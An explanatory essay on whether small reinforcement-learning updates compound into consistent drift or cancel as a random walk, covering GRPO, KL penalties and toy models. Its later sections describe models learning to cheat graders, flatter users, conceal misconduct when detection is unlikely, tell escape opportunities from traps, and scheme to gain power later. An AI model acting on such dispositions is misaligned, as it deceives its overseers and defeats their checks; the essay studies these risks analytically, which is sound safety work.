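# Consistent Drift and Random Walk in Accumulated Reinforcement-Learning Updates

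## How reinforcement learning adds up small updates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to improve skills such as mathematics and programming, and to shape how the model treats its users. Each adjustment is tiny, but a run makes thousands of them, and each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

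Some AI safety researchers worry that if every training step pushes a model slightly toward a bad habit, such as flattering its users, the habit could be strong by the end of the run even though no single step did much. Others reply that pushes add up this way only when they agree in direction, and that pushes in random directions mostly cancel.

### One update, in order

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a technical report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. An update begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The current model writes a group of separate attempts, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 attempts per question. A grader then scores each attempt. The grader may be a program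 that checks the final answer and gives 1 or 0, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

Next the algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Finally, GRPO changes the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's score with a prediction from another network, which must also be trained and is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need that network.

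If most attempts in a group get the same score, advantages shrink toward zero and the group adds little to the update, however many of the attempts were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Division by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect, which is to discard the absolute size of the differences. Suppose a reward model gives five attempts 0.50 and three attempts 0.51. The three get advantages of about +1.3 and the five about −0.8, exactly as if the scores had been 1 and 0. So a very slight preference in the grader can produce a full-sized push, provided nothing else separates the scores. (Some versions, including the one in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator, which damps only differences of about that constant's size.)

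GRPO calculates one advantage for the whole attempt and applies it to every token, so each step gets equal credit whatever it contributed. For example, a compliment at the top of an answer gets the same credit as the line that fixed the bug. *FIPO* (2026) singles out this equal credit as a weakness. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that developers accept it because whether a program passes its tests is a property of the whole answer, and nobody has a good way to score single tokens. He adds that the noise in such an update can grow, at worst, with the square of the attempt's length. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, but that requires a reward model able to judge steps.

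In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how far one update moves the model in an idealised case where the algorithm can adjust the probability of each option freely. To a first approximation, the logarithm of an option's probability changes by the step size times the option's advantage, measured against the average over all the options.

Clipping and the KL penalty limit how far training moves the model. Clipping caps how much one update may change a token's probability. Once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The KL penalty grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

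Clipping limits each step but not the total change, because it measures change from the model that sampled the current group, and training keeps updating that model. The KL penalty measures change from the reference model, so it grows as changes accumulate, whatever their direction. How strongly it limits them depends on its weight, which DeepSeek's researchers set at 0.04, and on whether the reference stays fixed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, which returns the penalty to zero.

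### Dispositions, and a score to follow them by

A disposition is a tendency to act or reason in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering the user or working out what the grader will reward. An environment is a task or family of tasks, together with the grader that rewards attempts at it. A single training run may mix a great many environments.

The disposition score is the log-odds that the model acts on a given disposition. If the probability is p, the score is ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 10% gives −2.2, and 99% gives 4.6. Log-odds are useful here because, in the approximation of Chen and colleagues, each update adds to the logarithm of a probability, so the effects of successive updates on the score add up. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post about how patterns of reasoning spread during training, makes an equivalent choice in its mathematical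 model. The same change in score can mean very different changes in probability. A rise of one point takes a disposition from 50% to 73%, but takes a rare one only from 0.09% to 0.25%, which few users would notice.

Suppose users submit a faulty program and the grader runs tests on the repaired version. The model writes eight attempts, three of which open by praising the user's code. The praise doesn't affect the test results. By chance, two of the three flattering attempts pass, compared with two of the five plain ones. The mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1.

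| Kind of attempt | Number | Passed (+1) | Failed (−1) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1/3 |
| Plain | 5 | 2 | 3 | −1/5 |

If the two options in the formula are "flattering" and "plain", and the step size is 0.01, a value picked for illustration, the disposition score for flattery rises by 0.01 × (1/3 + 1/5), or about 0.005. This raises the probability of flattery from 37.5% to 37.6%, though nobody intended to reward it. If one flattering attempt and three plain ones had passed, the score would have fallen by the same amount.

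It is impossible to tell from the update alone whether the link between praise and passing was luck. If the grader is a test suite, it probably was, and the next group may well push the other way. If the grader were a reward model trained on the judgements of people who enjoy compliments, the update would be calculated in the same way, but the next group would probably push in the same direction again. The example also covers only one environment. A real network uses the same weights in every environment, so an update made in one can change behaviour in another. The extent of this effect is called transfer.

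### The compounding claim and the objection

The compounding claim, as an argument, goes like this:

1. Each update moves a disposition score slightly, toward whatever went with high scores in that batch.
2. A run makes thousands of updates, and their effects persist.
3. For some bad dispositions, successive pushes point the same way, across steps and across environments.
4. So a slight push toward such a disposition ends in a large shift.

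The objection keeps the opening premises and disputes the third:

1. Each update moves a disposition score slightly, toward whatever went with high scores in that batch.
2. A run makes thousands of updates, and their effects persist.
3. For most dispositions, the direction of the push varies at random with the task, the grader and the luck of sampling, and averages about zero.
4. So the pushes mostly cancel, and the net shift grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

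The argument depends most on premise 3. Its two versions can both be true, since one is about some dispositions and the other is about most. If both are true, it is more useful to ask which dispositions each version describes.

*Physics of RL* states the compounding claim as its starting hypothesis, that "a cognitive pattern that correlates with high reward will increase throughout RL". It takes the idea from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which describes patterns of computation inside a model as gaining or losing influence according to the rewards their behaviour brings. Ajeya Cotra's July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* has an earlier form of premise 3. Cotra argues that human evaluators make mistakes a capable model can foresee, so telling them the truth will sometimes earn less reward than telling them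 what they believe. She thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will favour good behaviour when that behaviour "predictably and consistently gets less reward than a salient alternative". Her argument depends on the evaluators' mistakes being systematic, because a model could not foresee random ones.

The mathematical basis for the objection is a result from Chen and colleagues. If a coin flip decides each attempt's reward, GRPO's advantages are symmetrical around zero, so the average attempt gets no push either way. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give a more general version in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*. They examine the hypothesis that an aligned model will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, then challenge it. Alignment may be a rare and specific condition that random changes tend to spoil, but misalignment that stays hidden from developers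 is a specific condition too, so some asymmetry would have to explain why changes lead from one to the other. They suggest that many more goals may be compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but say that as far as they know nobody has tested this. They guess that the drift hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic.

The shared premises also have weaknesses. An update can only strengthen behaviour the model has tried. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that many current models probably finish training without some forms of cheating that the reward would favour, because they never tried them. Updates also may not persist, since a strong KL penalty with a fixed reference pulls the model back towards it, and later training may undo earlier changes.

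The pushes on a disposition also may not cancel even when the reward does not favour it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through a case with three options, two that complete the task for the same reward and one that earns less. In its equations, the push on each option is proportional to the option's advantage multiplied by the probability of sampling it. The two successful options have equal advantages, so the more common one gets the bigger push, and its lead keeps growing as long as the lower-reward option has any probability left. A habit that doesn't affect the reward can spread in this way if the model leaned toward it at the start. When Geodesic simulated training with sampled attempts, runs that began evenly balanced ended in quite different places, because later updates amplified chance differences from early in training. Larger batches and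 smaller steps made the outcomes vary less.

If real training behaves like this, pushes that begin as chance do not stay independent, and the objection's arithmetic is valid only if they do. But the effect depends on which idealised equations are used. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the probability of sampling an option cancels out on average, so two equally rewarded options would tend to keep their ratio. Geodesic lists the choice of equations as an open question and warns that toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

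### Two senses of "drift"

Probability theory and population genetics use the word "drift" in opposite senses. In probability theory, the drift of a random process is its average movement per step, the directed part that remains once the noise has averaged out. In population genetics, drift is the random change in how common a gene variant is, caused by chance in who leaves offspring rather than by selection.

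Writers on AI use "drift" loosely, and in both senses. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* uses it for any departure from the reference model when it credits the KL penalty with limiting drift. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses a "random drift" hypothesis, in which noise or regularisation alters goals that training does not directly select for. Clymer and colleagues use the word in a sense close to the geneticists', but they liken the effect of drift to "adding a tiny loss term to incentivize misalignment", and a loss term pushes in a definite direction. One reader objected that if the cause is reinforcement learning on a goal other than alignment, "that doesn't sound like drift to me".

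Here, consistent drift means movement caused by pushes whose average is not zero, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. A random walk means movement caused by independent pushes that average zero. Under the compounding claim, a bad disposition would drift consistently, while under the objection it would follow a random walk.

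## The arithmetic of adding up pushes

Consistent drift becomes distinguishable from a random walk only after many updates have added up, and a simple model shows how large the difference becomes and how soon. In the model, each training step adds a push to the disposition score. Each push is the sum of a constant m and a random part with mean zero and standard deviation s. The random parts are independent, so knowing one does not help predict the others.

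### Growth with the number of steps

After T steps, the average pushes add up to mT. The random total takes a little more work. Its square contains the square of each step's random push, which averages s², and the product of every pair of pushes from different steps. The average product of two independent pushes equals the product of their averages, which is zero, so the pairs contribute nothing on average. That leaves s²T for the average square, and a typical size of s√T. So:

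net movement after T steps ≈ mT ± s√T

Roughly two runs in three end inside this range. Four times as many steps produce four times the drift but only twice the random movement, so any average push other than zero overtakes the random part eventually. The two are equal when mT = s√T, which gives the crossover time:

T* = (s / m)²

If m is 0.001 and s is 0.05, the random part of a step is typically 50 times the average push, so nobody could spot the drift from one update. The crossover comes at 50², or 2,500, steps.

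| Steps | Drift (mT) | Random movement (s√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

A disposition might start at a probability of 1%, a score of −4.6. Over 100 steps, the drift raises the probability only to 1.1%, while luck alone could easily take it to 0.6% or 1.6%. After 10,000 steps, the average run reaches 99.5%, and even a run one standard deviation below average reaches 60%.

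The random walk can also do harm. With the same s and no average push, about one run in six would go from 1% to 60% or more over 10,000 steps, and about as many would fall below 0.01%. The objection that pushes mostly cancel is correct about the rate of growth, but the size of the remainder depends on s.

Short experiments are a poor way to find a drift of this kind. After 100 steps the random movement is five times the drift, so a researcher would have to average 25 runs, again 2,500 steps in total, just to make the two equal.

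Halving the step size halves both m and s, so it leaves the crossover where it was. A larger batch is different, because averaging over more attempts shrinks the random part and leaves the average push alone. It is therefore more natural to count attempts than steps. Let p be the share of attempts that show the disposition, and let g be their edge, the amount by which they outscore the other attempts, in standard deviations of the group's scores. If luck in sampling is the only source of noise, drift overtakes it after about

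1 / (g² × p(1 − p)) attempts.

A statistician would also begin to notice the difference in scores at roughly this sample size. When half the attempts pass, an edge of 0.01 means that attempts showing the disposition have a pass rate half a percentage point higher than the rest. The accumulated effect of this edge exceeds the noise after 40,000 attempts if half of them show the disposition, and after about a million if only 1% do.

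Large training runs far exceed these numbers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement-learning run of more than 100 million attempts on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. With that many attempts, an edge of 0.001 is about enough even for a disposition that appears 1% of the time, provided the edge is averaged over everything the model trains on. So luck in sampling is unlikely to mask a consistent preference in a run of that size. How far the score moves depends on the step size.

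### Growth with reused environments

The calculation so far assumes that every departure from the average push is random and independent of the others, but some departures repeat. A test suite may happen to favor cautious code, or a grader to give confident answers higher scores. Each will push the model in its own direction every time the model trains on it.

Suppose each environment has its own fixed push. Across all the environments a developer might have picked, these pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If each of 10,000 steps uses a new environment, the square-root law applies, and the typical total movement is 0.01 × √10,000, or 1.

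Now suppose that the developer picks 100 environments and reuses them throughout. Their pushes won't cancel exactly. The average of 100 such numbers is typically 0.01 ÷ √100, or 0.001, in one direction or the other. The model receives this leftover average at every step, so after 10,000 steps it has moved by about 10. In general, with K environments in equal use, the typical movement is

0.01 × T / √K

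Here the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square root. A chance imbalance in the choice of environments acts like a consistent drift, even though the average push over all possible environments is zero.

Using more environments reduces the movement, but slowly, and only if the developer uses them evenly. If one of 100 environments takes half the steps, its push dominates, and the movement is about as large as with only four environments used equally. Pushes also fail to cancel when environments have something in common, such as the same reward model. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the movement is still about 32 even with a new environment at each step, because the common part never averages out.

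| Environments over 10,000 steps | Typical movement |
|---|---|
| A fresh, independent one at every step | 1 |
| 1,000 fixed, in equal use | 3 |
| 100 fixed, in equal use | 10 |
| 100 fixed, one of which takes half the steps | 50 |
| A fresh one at every step, with correlation 0.1 | 32 |

So the square-root law needs fresh, independent draws, which a long list of environments does not guarantee. Reuse is common, at least for individual tasks. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained a model for 500 steps on 480 prompts, 32 at a time, so each prompt came up about 33 times. A prompt is a much smaller unit than a family of tasks with its own grader, and two prompts with the same grader are likely to push the model toward whatever that grader rewards.

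Repeating a run with new random seeds averages out sampling luck, but if the repeats all use the same 100 environments, they will all move the same way. Their agreement doesn't show that most environments push in that direction. To test that, a researcher would have to train on a different selection of environments. More attempts don't help either, since they reduce sampling luck but not the imbalance between environments.

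### Pulls toward the starting point

Nothing in the model so far opposes the movement. Suppose now that each step also pulls the score back toward its starting value, by a fraction k of the distance it has moved. The drift stops growing when the pull equals the average push, at a distance of

m / k

The score covers about 63% of that distance in the first 1/k steps. With m and k both at 0.001, the average shift levels off at 1, whereas without the pull it would reach 10 after 10,000 steps. The pull also limits the random walk to a typical size of s / √(2k), or about 1.1 here. With a pull ten times weaker, the average shift levels off at 10 and the random spread at 3.5, although the average shift has reached only 6.3 after 10,000 steps. A strong pull can therefore keep the drift within the noise indefinitely, but a weak one only delays when the drift exceeds the noise.

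Whether such a pull exists depends on the direction in which the weights move. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, work this out for evolution strategies, an alternative to reinforcement learning that tries random changes to the weights and combines them according to their scores. They split the movement of the weights into a signal, which leads toward better performance, and a diffusion, which comes from the random trials. The task pulls the weights back when they stray in directions that affect performance, but not in other directions. In those other directions, the squared distance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, as their weight measurements confirm for evolution strategies. Their idealised version of GRPO doesn't move in them because it has no noise, but real GRPO has noise from sampling. By the same reasoning, a programming task would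 pull a model back from a habit that breaks its code, but not from a habit of opening with a compliment.

Developers can add a pull deliberately with the KL penalty. Take a model that chooses between two kinds of answer, one of which earns d more reward on average. The training objective is the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the reference model. Raising the probability of the better-paid kind by a small amount adds d to the reward, per unit of probability. It adds to the penalty b times the distance that the log-odds have already moved from the reference. The gain and the cost balance when

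shift in log-odds = d / b

If a model starts at the reference, the reward difference can't move it further than this on average, however long training lasts. With a reward difference of 0.01 and DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.04, the limit is 0.25, enough to raise a disposition from 10% to 12.5%. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the limit is 10, enough to raise the same disposition to more than 99.9%.

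In GRPO the limit is looser than it looks, because d must be the difference in advantages, not in raw scores. In the earlier example, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages that differ by about 2. Even a weight of 0.04 then permits a shift of about 50 points, so the limit has no practical effect.

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Hoy and colleagues describe a weight of zero as common practice, and zero is the default in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. With b at zero, the formula sets no limit. Developers who do use the penalty calculate it on the model's attempts in training, so it does not directly protect behaviour that appears only in other situations.

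There may be a weaker pull toward the starting model even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* found that, at equal accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. The paper attributes this to training on the model's own attempts, which favours solutions to the task that are close to the starting model in KL divergence. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that models trained with automatically checkable rewards stay close to the pretrained model and improve mainly on easy problems.

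This kind of closeness is a poor safeguard against the growth of a rare disposition. A tenfold rise from 0.01% to 0.1% moves the disposition score by 2.3 but adds only about 0.0014 to the KL divergence. The same change in score starting from 50% adds about 0.39. A model can therefore stay very near its starting point on average while a rare disposition becomes many times more common. A preference for nearby solutions also does nothing to stop a movement that the reward favours, unlike a pull that strengthens with distance.

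A habit can also change when no reward applies to it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes how supervised training taught the model to answer in the user's script, at rates between 93.5% and 99.1% in one set of tests. According to the report, such a convention can disappear quickly if no reward in the later reinforcement learning covers it, even while reasoning scores improve. One plausible reason is that an unrewarded habit can still correlate with higher or lower task scores, which gives it an average push that nobody chose.

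### Feedback from how often a behaviour appears

The calculations above keep m constant. In training, the push on a behaviour depends on how often the model shows it. Reflection AI uses an equation modelled on population genetics, in which the disposition score changes at a rate of about

2c × g × p(1 − p)

where c is a constant of the training recipe, and g and p are the edge and the share, as before. The rate is highest when half the attempts show the behaviour, and about 25 times lower when only 1% do. By this equation, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. With a constant push it would take only about twice as long. Rare dispositions would therefore spend a long time barely moving, then rise quickly.

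Reflection AI's researchers estimated c from one completed run and tested the approach on 318 runs. A version of the equation for the reward itself predicted how much each component of the reward would improve, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. A simpler forecast, based on the share of problems the model could solve in at least one of several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted, from measurements taken before training, whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and the researchers used such forecasts to suppress unnecessary formatting. This is good evidence that consistent pushes add up predictably in a real training pipeline, though it comes from the developer's own account. It is weaker evidence about habits that no grader detects. According to the equation, behaviours with no edge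 stay at their starting share.

Other equations give feedback even between equally rewarded behaviours. Geodesic's toy model, described earlier, has this property, and Barzdukas and colleagues published a proof of it. Suppose a model solves a task by method A in 10% of attempts and by method B in 5%, fails in the rest, and earns the same reward for either method. The proof uses the reciprocal of each option's weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. These reciprocals start at 10 for A and 20 for B. Under gradient ascent they fall at the same speed because the rewards are equal, so the difference between them stays at 10. When A's reciprocal has fallen to 1, B's has fallen to 11, which makes A 11 times as common as B, up from twice as common at the start. The model then uses A in 88% of attempts and B in 8%, and fails in 4%.

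A's lead grew although A never earned more reward than B. This doesn't contradict Reflection AI's equation, which compares a behaviour with all the alternatives together. Method A has an edge over the alternatives as long as most of them are failures. A compliment that is equally common in successes and failures has no such edge.

The result also depends on the kind of update. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the ratio would stay at 2 under a natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the model's outputs rather than its parameters. They leave open whether A eventually takes over completely under the ordinary gradient.

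### Early luck in the toy simulations

If A and B start with equal shares, the equations have no lead to amplify, so only chance can separate them. Geodesic ran its toy model in two ways to study this. In exact-gradient runs, the computer calculates the average update over every possible attempt, so the starting point fully determines the path, and equal shares of the two successful options stay equal. In finite-sample runs, the computer draws a small group of attempts at each step and updates on those alone, as real training does. These runs, mentioned earlier, started balanced but ended in different places.

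*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that for a model of this type the sampled update equals the exact gradient on average, so the luck doesn't come from a bias in sampling. But if A happens to come up more often in the first group, its share rises, and the average push at the next step favours A too. A random walk would be as likely to reverse as to continue.

Geodesic also simulated a case with unequal rewards. The model can attempt a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat the grader, which always succeeds. In exact-gradient runs where both options start equally likely, the model ends up cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, faithful attempts become more common at first because the model samples them more often, and for a while the model appears honest. But as the average reward approaches 0.8, the advantage of a faithful attempt shrinks toward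 zero, while a cheating attempt still scores well above average. With enough further training, the model learns to cheat.

With finite sampling, the starting point predicts the outcome less reliably. Some starting points led to the faithful option in exact-gradient runs of a given length but to cheating in a number of sampled runs, because a few cheating attempts came up early. So luck can speed up or delay a consistent drift, but it doesn't remove it in this model, where the exact-gradient path always eventually reaches the highest-reward option.

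Whether early luck can become permanent depends on how fast the algorithm commits to what it has sampled. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures this speed with a "committal rate", α. If a model samples one option t times in a row, the combined probability of all the others shrinks roughly as 1/t^α. For the ordinary gradient in the toy model, α is 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the model will eventually sample something else, though possibly long after a real run would have ended. A sampled natural gradient commits faster, so the chances of sampling an alternative add up to a finite total, and the model can settle permanently on a worse option. This makes the natural gradient riskier than the ordinary one when both rely on samples, even though the exact natural gradient preserves the balance between equally good options.

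Geodesic's simulations cover one task with three options, but lock-in also appears in real, though small, language models. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 85 million parameters from scratch on games about obstacles and tools. For example, a key usually opens a chest, but after it fails twice, the other tool is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the games in the pretraining data showed this switch, then applied GRPO. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.

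The best predictor of whether the model learned to switch was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, as estimated from the model before training. The chance of learning the habit was 10% with 10 such groups expected over the run, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. Near the 50% point, identical set-ups had different outcomes by chance. When switching was too rare at the start, training reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half, even though it was the better choice. The model kept earning rewards with the key, and each reward made it more likely to use the key again and less likely to switch. In a separate test, adding a strong KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by about half.

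Two of the group's other experiments show that progress accumulates below the threshold, before the habit is visible. When the researchers spent their whole budget on one continuous run, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch. When they divided the budget into eight runs, each starting from the original model, at least one of the eight learned to switch in only 3 of 10 cases. Reusing problems also helped: with the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs learned the habit when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. Success on a problem made the next success on it more likely, so the pushes from repeated problems were not independent.

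The threshold of 35 is specific to these games and this recipe, and switching earned a reward. Geodesic proposes a similar experiment for habits that don't affect the reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" while reasoning about code. It would teach the habit at several starting rates, train the model on the task, and measure how much of the habit remains.

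## Arguments about which dispositions are pushed the same way everywhere

Training on many environments averages out pushes in different directions and leaves the push that the environments share. A bad disposition compounds only if the environments share a push toward it. Most work on which dispositions meet this condition consists of arguments and toy models, and the arguments are easier to compare once the requirements for a shared push are explicit.

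### Three conditions

A disposition gets a consistent push if it meets three conditions:

- Reward: attempts that show it score higher than other attempts in most environments.
- Presence: the model already shows it in some attempts, so training has something to strengthen.
- Transfer: an update to it in one environment also changes it in others.

All three follow from the account of training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, and they fit into one expression. Take Reflection AI's equation for the growth of a behaviour and add up the contributions of all the environments. The push on the disposition score in environment i is then proportional to

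the sum over all j of t(j→i) × g(j) × p(j)(1 − p(j))

where g and p are the disposition's edge and share in environment j, and t is the transfer from j to i. An environment with a zero in any of these factors contributes nothing.

Whether a disposition gains on average depends on the size of its edge in each environment as well as the sign, so helping in most environments is only a rough guide. A disposition with an edge of 0.01 in 90 environments and −0.1 in the other 10 has an average edge of −0.001, even though it helps in most of them.

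Broad dispositions have an advantage because they transfer between tasks. *The behavioral selection model* compares them to the general patterns that a language model learns from text. Each passage teaches the model about both that passage and language in general, and the next passage reinforces only the lessons about language. Similarly, a motive that helps in every environment is reinforced in every environment. But according to the post, this advantage has a limit. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, such as one reward model and some test suites, a model could earn the maximum reward with one narrow motive for each.

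Training does not directly push a disposition that never affects the reward. Geodesic's example is a model that completes coding tasks while feeling either happy or distressed. Geodesic also simulated a model with an ineffective pattern of thinking, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that acts just like the aligned one in training but differently elsewhere. As in Geodesic's simpler model, the more common of the two successful patterns widened its lead. Runs that ended with opposite motives looked identical throughout training, because the reward depended only on actions.

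### The candidates

The table applies the conditions to the dispositions that writers mention most often. Its entries are judgements based on argument, and for most of them nobody has published measurements across many environments.

| Disposition | Raises reward in most environments? | Already present? | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Persistence | Yes, unless effort costs reward | Yes | Probably |
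| Reward-seeking | If the model can work out what the grader wants | Rarely | Probably |
| Flattery | Only where people's tastes affect the grade | Yes | Perhaps among similar graders |
| Concealing misconduct | Where graders punish only what they detect | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Goals beyond the episode | Not in themselves | Unclear | Unclear |
| Habits useful in one environment | No | Varies | Little |

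General skills, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts, meet the conditions for consistent drift most easily. So consistent drift is also how training produces the improvements developers want.

Persistence is similar, because trying again after a failure raises the expected reward wherever a second attempt might succeed. A grader that scores only the result gives no credit for stopping to ask the user or admitting defeat, so it may also strengthen persistence where stopping would be better. A penalty for long answers pushes against persistence.

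Flattery may be rewarded in some environments but not others, since some reward models may favour it but it doesn't affect test suite results. Environments where flattery has no effect on reward lower its average edge without making it negative. If flattery has an edge of 0.05 in one environment in five and none elsewhere, its average edge is 0.01, which is still enough for its cumulative effect to exceed sampling noise early in a large run. Whether the model then learns to flatter everywhere, or only in conversations that resemble the ones where flattery was rewarded, depends on transfer.

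Some habits, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, earn reward in only one kind of environment. Training can push such a habit the same way thousands of times, but the habit may stay confined to that environment. *The behavioral selection model* cites an experimental model from Anthropic that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up post, lists flattery and hard-coded test answers as parts of a possible "kludge", a collection of narrow motives that together earn high reward.

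The follow-up post argues that the difference between a kludge of narrow habits and a single broad motive matters even when both produce the same behaviour in training. A capable model motivated by reward would look for new ways to get it in new situations, while a model with only narrow habits probably wouldn't pursue strategies unlike any it had practised.

### Concealment and the chance of detection

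Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training against misconduct will teach a model to avoid getting caught. His argument applies to rewards that depend only on a model's visible behavior and its results, which includes nearly all rewards in use. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Because some violations will always escape notice, training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", and Byrnes expects the model to learn the more consistently rewarded disposition.

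In an invented example, a shortcut gains 0.3 points if the grader misses it and loses 1 point if the grader catches it, so taking it raises the average score only when the chance of detection is below 23%. If the grader catches 80% of shortcuts, a model that takes every one loses an average of 0.74 points per shortcut. But if the model can recognise cases where the chance of detection is only 5%, it gains an average of about 0.24 points by taking the shortcut in those cases.

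So the push toward concealment, like the one in Cotra's argument, depends on mistakes that the model can predict. If the grader missed one shortcut in five at random, training would still discourage all shortcuts. One reader similarly replied to Byrnes that AI assistants that help people supervise training don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the model can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes answered that his claim is about what the model would want to do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught, and that the model may never be sure.

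Byrnes describes a continuous path by which a model could develop a tendency to conceal its actions. It might begin by not mentioning something barely worth mentioning, then make its work hard to follow, and end by actively hiding evidence of what it did. *The behavioral selection model* suggests how this progression could be interrupted. If the grader catches a crude cheat a few times early in training, the model may stop trying anything like it and never discover the subtle version that would have been rewarded.

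Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning handles exceptions well when they affect the reward, so training won't necessarily settle on a rule without exceptions just because it is simpler. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man learns to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. He also doubts that developers can remove a model's wish to break rules by staging fake opportunities and punishing the model for taking them. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been recaptured several times, who still wants to escape and has learned which exits the guards watch. He expects the model to learn which opportunities are traps in the same way.

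Another reply is that rewards depend on what a model did over a limited period, so they should favour a grab for power only if the benefit comes within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answers that people plan far beyond anything they have experienced; his ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. But that answer relies on the kind of AI he mainly has in mind, a future system that learns and plans as the brain does. He thinks the argument would apply equally to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning, which he says is not yet the case. For current models, the narrower claim that a predictable gap in detection creates a consistent push has the most direct support.

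### Scheming and the cost of extra reasoning

Concealing a shortcut earns reward on the task at hand, but having a goal that extends beyond the episode earns no extra reward by itself. An episode is the period of activity that training pushes the model to do well in. A goal that extends beyond it can persist through training only if it produces behaviour that scores well for some other reason.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines one such reason. He defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and tries to score well so that it or other AI systems can gain power later. His argument for expecting schemers is that scoring well in training may be a good way to gain power, because it gets the model into use with its goals intact. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to score well, whereas the goals that produce high scores without scheming are much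 more specific. Training might reach one of the many schemer-like goals by chance and then reinforce it, or it might turn the model into a schemer because that was the easiest way to improve its score.

Carlsmith's case against expecting scheming begins with the doubt that scoring well would protect a model's goals, since training keeps changing the model. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that a schemer's goal might "float around". Models that seek power for different purposes behave alike in training, so the reward doesn't keep the purpose fixed. If only chance changes the purpose, it follows a random walk, even if training consistently pushes the model toward scheming.

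The rest of his case concerns pressures against scheming. A schemer has to work out that a high score serves its long-term goal and check whether to stop cooperating yet. Other models can skip this reasoning, which takes time and attention that could go to the task. Developers could make this a bigger disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps. Before a model understands that it is in training, it also loses reward whenever schemer-like goals lead it to sacrifice its score.

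Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the reasoning that scheming requires outweighs a benefit other writers attribute to scheming, which is that many different goals can lead to it, so training can arrive at a simpler one. But he allows that the disadvantage may be too small to matter compared with everything else that affects training.

If the extra reasoning that scheming requires lowers scores even slightly, the effect could become large over training. A schemer would do this reasoning in every environment, so the push against scheming would be consistent. If half the attempts involve the extra reasoning and it lowers their scores by 0.001 standard deviations, the accumulated effect exceeds the random variation from sampling after about four million attempts, and the largest runs make far more. But a grader that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize a few extra sentences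 of thought. Under such a grader, the reasoning has no effect on the average score unless it sometimes causes errors or uses up a limit on length. Time pressure in training would discourage scheming by making the extra reasoning lower the score.

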